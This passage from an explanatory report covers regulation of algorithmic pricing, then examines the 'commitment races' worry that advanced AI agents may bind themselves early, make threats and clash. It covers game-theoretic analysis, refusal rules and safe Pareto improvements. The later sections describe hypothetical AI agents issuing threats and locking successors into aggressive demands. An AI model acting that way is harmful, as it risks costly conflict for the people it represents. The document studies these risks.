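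In the model, any firm would gain by being the only one to leave the data service, but it would gain 4.5 times as much if its rival left instead. This may be why no retailer had left voluntarily. Under the settlement, Coles agreed to leave first and stay out for five years, according to the University of Liverpool's *The unwelcome effects of limiting price information sharing among oligopoly rivals* (2026). Few pricing programs come with such a public and lasting restriction. A follow-up study, *Price Coordination with Asymmetric Information Sharing* (2024), warns that removing only one firm from a data service may not stop coordination. The Liverpool summary suggests that removing more than one might.

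### Rules on when petrol prices may rise

Other governments have limited price changes for every station equally. According to *'Breaking the cycle'* (2026), an Austrian regulation in force since 2011 allows petrol stations to raise prices only once a day, at noon, and was recently extended to the end of 2028. Stations may cut prices at any time. The evidence on prices is mixed. *Tackling High Fuel Prices* (Rengier and Preetz, 2026) cites studies that found benefits, others that found higher margins for oil companies, and a recent one that found no significant effect.

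Germany introduced a similar rule on April 1, 2026. Jung, Schildknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Prices, Higher Margins?*, compared margins at about 15,000 stations in the two weeks before and after. Petrol margins rose by 5 to 6 cents a litre, while diesel margins showed no clear change. Prices had peaked seven or eight times a day before the rule, but afterwards they peaked once, at noon. Margins were lower in the morning and higher from noon to midnight, so drivers who could choose when to fill up could more easily find a good price.

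The rule makes low prices more binding than high ones. A station that sets its noon price too low must wait a day to raise it, whereas one that starts too high can cut its price within minutes. This gives every station a reason to start high. The rule also restricts all stations to raising prices at noon, so a station that raises its price then knows that its competitors can't raise theirs later that day.

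Other factors may have caused part of the increase. The rule took effect everywhere on the same day, so the researchers had no unaffected stations for comparison, and the war in Iran had disrupted fuel markets a month earlier. The effect also weakened during the two weeks after the change. But Autohaus' *12-Uhr-Regel* reports that the government's own first evaluation also suggests that fuel probably did not become cheaper. The Bundesregierung's *Fuel tax and petrol station regulations* reports that stations now change their prices six or seven times a day, compared with up to 22 times before.

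ntv's *Wird die 12-Uhr-Regel an Tankstellen wieder abgeschafft?* (2026) reported that prices had not fallen as hoped and that abolishing the rule was under discussion. dpa-AFX's *Kritik an Spritpreisregel* (2026) reported that the Bundesrat, which represents the German states, was due to consider the rule in September 2026 at Schleswig-Holstein's initiative.

### What a marketplace can change

A marketplace can weaken sellers' commitments without restricting their software. In *Platform design when sellers use pricing algorithms* (2023), Justin Johnson, Andrew Rhodes and Matthijs Wildenbeest studied rules that give more exposure to sellers who cut their prices. The simplest rule shows customers only the cheapest offers. Under a stronger rule, a seller that wins the prominent position with a price cut keeps that position until it raises its price or a rival undercuts it by a set margin.

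The stronger rule, which takes past prices into account, protects the price cutter from retaliation. Normally, a rival can match a cut at once and take back its customers, so cutting earns little. If matching is not enough to win back the position, the cut stays profitable for longer. In simulations with Q-learning programs, the programs could sometimes still share the market by taking turns under the simple rule. The stronger rule disrupted this and lowered prices.

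Such a rule is itself an automated commitment by the marketplace, and it works only if sellers expect the marketplace to keep it. A marketplace that earns a commission on each sale may prefer higher prices. *When AI Algorithms Conspire*, from the UW Foster School of Business, describes another simulation, in which the goal the platform gave its recommendation system changed the prices that sellers' programs reached.

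### What the new statutes prohibit

California's Assembly Bill 325, which took effect on January 1, 2026, regulates any "common pricing algorithm", meaning one that two or more persons use and that draws on competitors' data to influence prices or other terms. The law prohibits using or distributing such an algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, or while coercing someone else to adopt its recommendations. Two Amazon sellers using the same repricer might meet the definition, but they would break the law only if there was also an agreement or coercion.

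New York's law on rent-setting software took effect in December 2025. It bars landlords from setting rents on the recommendation of software that pools data from two or more landlords. The law covers software that collects and processes data on rents, vacancies or leases and recommends rents or other terms, and it also applies to companies that knowingly or recklessly operate such software. Like the RealPage settlement, it targets pooled data, but it goes further by prohibiting the recommendations themselves. RealPage sued in November 2025 to block the law on free-speech grounds.

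Neither California's law nor New York's applies to a pricing rule that one firm writes and adopts alone. In Brown and MacKay's model, a fast firm coerces its rival in the economic sense, by responding to the rival's prices. But the two firms share no algorithm, and nobody makes the rival adopt a recommended price, so California's ban on coercion would not apply. New York's law also doesn't cover a landlord who sets rents with a private program and only its own data.

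Lawyers disagree about how to fill this gap. Fisher (2025) finds no consensus on whether existing antitrust law covers programs that learn to collude by themselves. In *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response*, MacKay and Weinstein (2022) argue that a single firm with a better algorithm can harm consumers without collusion, and that this calls for a different kind of regulation. Chen (2026) proposes that regulators judge an algorithm by traits such as how firmly it commits its owner to a strategy. To do so, a regulator would need to know how often the owner can revise the program and how often anyone overrides it, which a website's prices alone do not reveal.

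## Does the evidence support the worry that AI agents will race to commit?

In 2019 Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, argued that advanced AI agents may bind themselves too soon, because whoever commits first can often dictate terms to whoever commits later. His essay, *The Commitment Races problem*, relies on game theory and thought experiments rather than data from deployed systems. Pricing and bargaining programs show only parts of such a race, and most lack at least one condition it needs.

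### How a race could start

The argument concerns agents that choose actions only for their expected consequences. Such an agent disregards whether its options result from the other side's bullying. It gives in to a threat if it expects resisting to turn out worse, and it makes threats whenever it expects others to give in.

Kokotajlo's main illustration is the game of chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other. The first number in each cell of the payoff table is the first driver's payoff.

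| | Second driver swerves | Second driver keeps going |
|---|---|---|
| First driver swerves | 1, 1 | 0, 2 |
| First driver keeps going | 2, 0 | −3, −3 |

If neither driver can commit, there is an equilibrium in which each keeps going a quarter of the time. They crash in one game out of 16, and each earns 0.75 on average. If the second driver sees the first throw his steering wheel out of the window, the second driver will get 0 by swerving or −3 by keeping going. He therefore swerves, and the first driver earns 2.

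The trick fails if both drivers do it at once. Suppose each must decide whether to throw out the wheel before looking at the other car, and the other driver throws it out with probability *p*. Throwing it out earns 2(1 − *p*) − 3*p* on average. Waiting earns 0 if the other driver has thrown out the wheel and 0.75 if not, which averages 0.75(1 − *p*). The two averages are equal when *p* is 5/17, about 29%. If both drivers throw out the wheel that often, they crash in about 12% of games and earn 0.53 each. The option to commit has nearly doubled the number of crashes and left both drivers worse off. They would avoid this if one always committed and the other always waited, but nothing in the game determines which driver should commit.

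For Kokotajlo, being first depends on what an agent knows rather than when it acts. An agent that has already seen or predicted the other side's commitment can do no better than adapt to it. Agents therefore have a reason to commit before they learn much about the other side, and even before they have thought much about bargaining. They would make wiser commitments if they all waited, but each loses if it is the one that waits.

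Commitments that sound reasonable can conflict. In Kokotajlo's example, two AIs each commit to punishing anyone who demands more than a fair share, but they define fairness differently. One uses the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could hope for. Suppose they are sharing 100 hours on a supercomputer, and agent A could use all of them but agent B only 50. The Nash solution gives each agent 50 hours, while the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives A about 67 and B about 33. If A insists on 67 and B on 50, they demand 117 hours between them, and each thinks the other is demanding more than a fair share.

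A collision also requires a delay between one side's commitment and the other side learning of it. DiGiovanni's 2026 *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a London research group, describes a hypothetical case in which two AIs can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of some resource. If verifying a commitment takes time, both AIs may commit before either sees the other's commitment. Schelling's bargainers had the same problem when their binding letters crossed in the post.

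Kokotajlo gives several reasons why AIs might race to commit more than people do. An AI could make a drastic commitment just by changing its code, and could more easily convince others that it had. Some AIs would be hard to retaliate against, and a bad reputation might deter them less. These are predictions about future systems, and Kokotajlo does not treat disaster as the default outcome.

### Refusing just often enough

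Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who has long worked on decision theory, argued in reply to the essay that races occur only between agents that respond foolishly to an opponent who seems committed. In his example, two players can share $10, and he considers $5 each fair. The other player demands $6 and threatens to leave both with nothing if he refuses. Yudkowsky would agree with a probability slightly below 5/6. The demand then earns slightly less than $6 × 5/6 = $5 on average, so the other player gains nothing by making it. Committing to the demand earlier doesn't help, because Yudkowsky would still agree with the same probability.

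The same rule covers larger demands. The table uses the exact break-even probabilities, so in practice the demander would do slightly worse.

| Demand | Chance of agreement | Demander's average | Responder's average | Average loss to both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 100% | $5.00 | $5.00 | $0.00 |
| $6 | 83% | $5.00 | $3.33 | $1.67 |
| $7 | 71% | $5.00 | $2.14 | $2.86 |
| $9 | 56% | $5.00 | $0.56 | $4.44 |

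Compared with a fair split, the responder bears the whole loss. Always accepting the $6 demand would give the responder $4, so refusing a sixth of the time costs 67 cents on average. The responder gains from the rule only if it discourages enough unfair demands. *Probabilistic Negotiation* explains that the responder shouldn't refuse every time because an unfair offer may be an honest mistake, and the rule is meant to remove the profit from unfair offers, not to retaliate.

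In chicken, following the rule means sometimes crashing on purpose. If a fair result is 1 each and the opponent has no steering wheel, the driver must keep going at least 20% of the time to hold the opponent's average payoff to 1 or less, since 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 3 = 1. At 20%, the driver averages −0.6, compared with 0 for always swerving. The rule is much harder to follow when a refusal could start a war than when it costs a few dollars.

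### When the demander has already committed

Yudkowsky's rule can't deter a demander who committed without expecting the other side to follow it, as DiGiovanni pointed out in the discussion of *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, an online posting of the same plan. Threatening someone known to follow the rule may be irrational, but the demander may have committed earlier, when it expected a different response.

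A few compliant responders can make such a gamble worthwhile. Suppose some people always agree to a $6 demand and the rest agree 80% of the time. Demanding $6 then earns more than $5 on average if more than one person in six always agrees. If the rest never agreed, more than five in six would have to always agree. Refusing more often therefore deters more demands, but it destroys more money when people make them anyway.

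In the discussion of *How to Give in to Threats Without Incentivizing Them*, one participant compares some opponents to boulders. A sensible agent gets out of a boulder's way, as long as doing so doesn't bring more of them. But if agents yield to such opponents, others gain by becoming unyielding or pretending to be, much like the bargainers in Abreu and Gul's model who pretend to be obstinate.

The parties may also disagree about what is fair. If one sincerely believes it deserves $6 and the other believes in an even split, they lose money through refusals even though neither meant to exploit the other. Another participant in the discussion of Kokotajlo's essay added that the demander can use the same rule against responders, punishing them according to how far their idea of fairness is from its own. Yudkowsky answered that sufficiently smart agents wouldn't reward an opponent for outmanoeuvring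 them in this way. The other participant asked why most of them would settle on that policy rather than a stubborn one.

Wei Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory, doubts that a good general solution exists. In this theory, an agent follows the policy it would have chosen before learning about its situation, which is like making many commitments at once. Dai wrote that he had worked on the problem on and off since 2009 without much progress, and didn't know how to extend Yudkowsky's reasoning beyond one particular game. He suggested that agents might just try to win the races as cleverly as they can, or mix racing with trade. Yudkowsky agreed that there was a basic problem he couldn't resolve, and said he had only been describing properties that a solution should have.

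Kokotajlo accepted Yudkowsky's reasoning but doubted that the AIs people build will follow it. Those AIs may instead follow standard game theory and choose their best response to what others do. So the two mainly disagree about which kinds of agents will exist, which can't be determined from the arithmetic.

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a 2025 post about artificial superintelligence, argues that agents don't need to hurry, because an agent has to decide only before it reads the others' commitments or before its own reasoning becomes too long for others to simulate. Neither deadline would force an agent to be rash. This may be true of agents that can simulate one another, but a purchasing agent whose supplier wants an answer by Friday also has an ordinary deadline. In another essay, *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*,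 DiGiovanni expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases but finds the usual arguments for this overconfident.

### Making a clash harmless

If agents can't agree on what is fair, they may still be able to make disagreement less harmful. A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how agents bargain that leaves every party at least as well off as before, whatever strategies they would otherwise have used. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) illustrates this with two countries that both want an oil-rich desert. Each country leaves the decision to a representative whose judgement it trusts.

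If both countries bring armies, their payoffs are the same as in the game of chicken above, with a war in place of the crash. If both instead send only their leaders, and both leaders demand the desert, there is no war and each country gets 1. But neither country will be the only one to leave its army at home, because the other could then invade.

The countries therefore publicly instruct their representatives to leave the army at home and to treat a clash of demands as if it were worth −3, each on the condition that the other country does the same. The representatives face the same choice as before, with the same payoffs to themselves, so they should make the same demands as they would have made with armies, and only the real result of a clash is different.

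| Who demands the desert | Real payoffs with armies | Real payoffs without armies |
|---|---|---|
| Only the first country | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only the second country | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Neither | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Both | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |

Neither country can lose by this, no matter how often the representatives clash. If each representative makes a demand a quarter of the time, the average payoff rises from 0.75 to 1. The countries don't need to predict what the representatives will do or agree on who deserves the desert.

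Tossing a coin for the desert would also prevent a war, but the countries may not agree to it. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) point out in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* that each side may expect the other to back down. A country that expects to get 2 has no reason to accept a coin toss worth 1 on average. They also show that side payments create more opportunities for safe improvements. In tests on randomly generated games, payments made these improvements considerably more common and larger.

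For the method to work, the representatives must treat the two games alike, and each country must be able to trust the other's instructions. Programs that read each other's code could provide that trust. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies simpler commitments, such as promises not to take certain actions, where the other side can detect a breach by watching what happens.

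A more serious difficulty is that a country might send a tougher representative once it knows that a clash is harmless, which would give the other country a reason to refuse the arrangement. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) prove that, under mild conditions on what the players believe about each other, each player prefers to use a program that can renegotiate when demands clash.

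However, the proof assumes that the players commit independently of each other, so it doesn't cover a race to commit first. It also assumes that they can verify how each other's programs would have responded to different commitments. DiGiovanni lists both assumptions as open problems and adds that agents might insist on different safe improvements, which would recreate the original dispute.

In one proposal, an AI gives its successor a surrogate goal, an extra goal that opponents can threaten instead of what the AI really values. DiGiovanni thinks this may work only if the AI does it before making any other bargaining commitments, so an early race to commit could rule out one of the proposed remedies for that race.

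### What a race needs, and what the evidence shows

Kokotajlo's race requires commitments that the other side can observe and that are hard to reverse. Each side must commit before learning what the other will do, and a clash must be damaging. Most of the commercial and experimental systems studied so far fail at least one of these conditions.

| Condition | Pricing and auctions | Bargaining |
|---|---|---|
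| The other side can observe the commitment | Rivals see prices but rarely code | eBay's thresholds are secret, and language models can't prove that a demand is final |
| The commitment is hard to reverse | Owners can usually change the rule | Agents can usually improve an offer, and staff may step in |
| The parties commit before learning about each other | Owners choose rules early, but the rules then respond to rivals | Owners set limits early, but agents then respond to offers |
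| A clash is costly | Firms lose some profit and can adjust the next day | Both sides lose the deal but can often trade elsewhere |

In pricing, the follower often gains more than the leader, so each seller has a reason to let someone else commit first. The follower does better in the two-shop example, in Musolff's model of resetting and in the Australian petrol market.

eBay's auctions show the opposite of a race, since many experienced bidders hold back their maximum until the last seconds. In Brown and MacKay's model, the fast firm does gain by having its rule in place before its rival chooses a price, but mainly because the rule responds to that price.

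Clashes between pricing rules also usually do little damage, because owners can change the rules as soon as they notice a problem. The public, five-year settlement that took Coles out of the petrol data service comes closest to meeting the first three conditions. But if a second retailer had also left, the result would not have resembled a crash.

Bargaining is closer to a race to commit, because holding firm can appeal to one side while wasting time or deals for both. Examples include the early programs that conceded late, the people who imitated stubborn computer players, and the language model that lost about half of its deals after training.

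None of these studies shows agents rushing to commit before the other side does. The researchers or the rules of the marketplace usually decided who could commit and when. A program that concedes late does the opposite of committing early, because it keeps the option to concede and hides how far it will eventually go.

### How far can the evidence be extended?

The best argument against expecting a race is that businesses have had strong incentives and many years to find profitable commitments, yet the ones they use are mostly responsive and easy to change. Firms want to be able to step in when a program makes a mistake, and courts enforce promises much more readily than threats. Sellers meet the same rivals every day, so they can learn from a clash and try something else. The strongest language models in recent tests also kept to their owners' limits while closing nearly every possible deal.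 If future agents are subject to the same courts, marketplaces and managers, commercial commitments may stay responsive and easy to change.

Kokotajlo is also less pessimistic than the essay suggests. He later wrote in the discussion that he expected advanced AIs to handle such conflicts better than people do, but he still counted the problem among his top priorities.

However, the absence of a race may be due more to the missing conditions than to any restraint in the programs, and those conditions could arise. Smart contracts can make a commitment hard to reverse, and proofs about code can make it visible. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* notes that transparent algorithms could make aggressive commitments more credible, even as they let agents verify cooperative ones. If two capable agents dealt with each other only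 once, over something neither could get elsewhere, they would have no later chance to correct a mistake.

Market data also provide little evidence about rare disasters. A repricer that makes one bad commitment in a thousand price changes loses its owner a few sales, then makes another thousand changes within weeks. The same failure rate would be alarming in negotiations where a clash could cause lasting damage. Researchers who study safe Pareto improvements mostly have such negotiations in mind, and online shops and petrol stations are not close parallels.

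The case against a race therefore seems stronger for ordinary commerce. The same evidence offers little reassurance about rare, high-stakes dealings, but it doesn't show that a race is likely there either. Kokotajlo's argument about those dealings still depends mainly on how well future agents reason about each other and what they can prove to each other.

The experiments also suggest that agents could end up with incompatible demands even if nobody decided to race. A commitment race requires agents that think strategically about going first, but language models sometimes hold a position out of habit. The Gemini sellers that stayed at an unprofitable opening price had started from the same number and stopped responding, and had not tried to commit before the others. Owners may not notice such habits, just as participants in Anthropic's pilot did not notice when a weaker model represented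 them.
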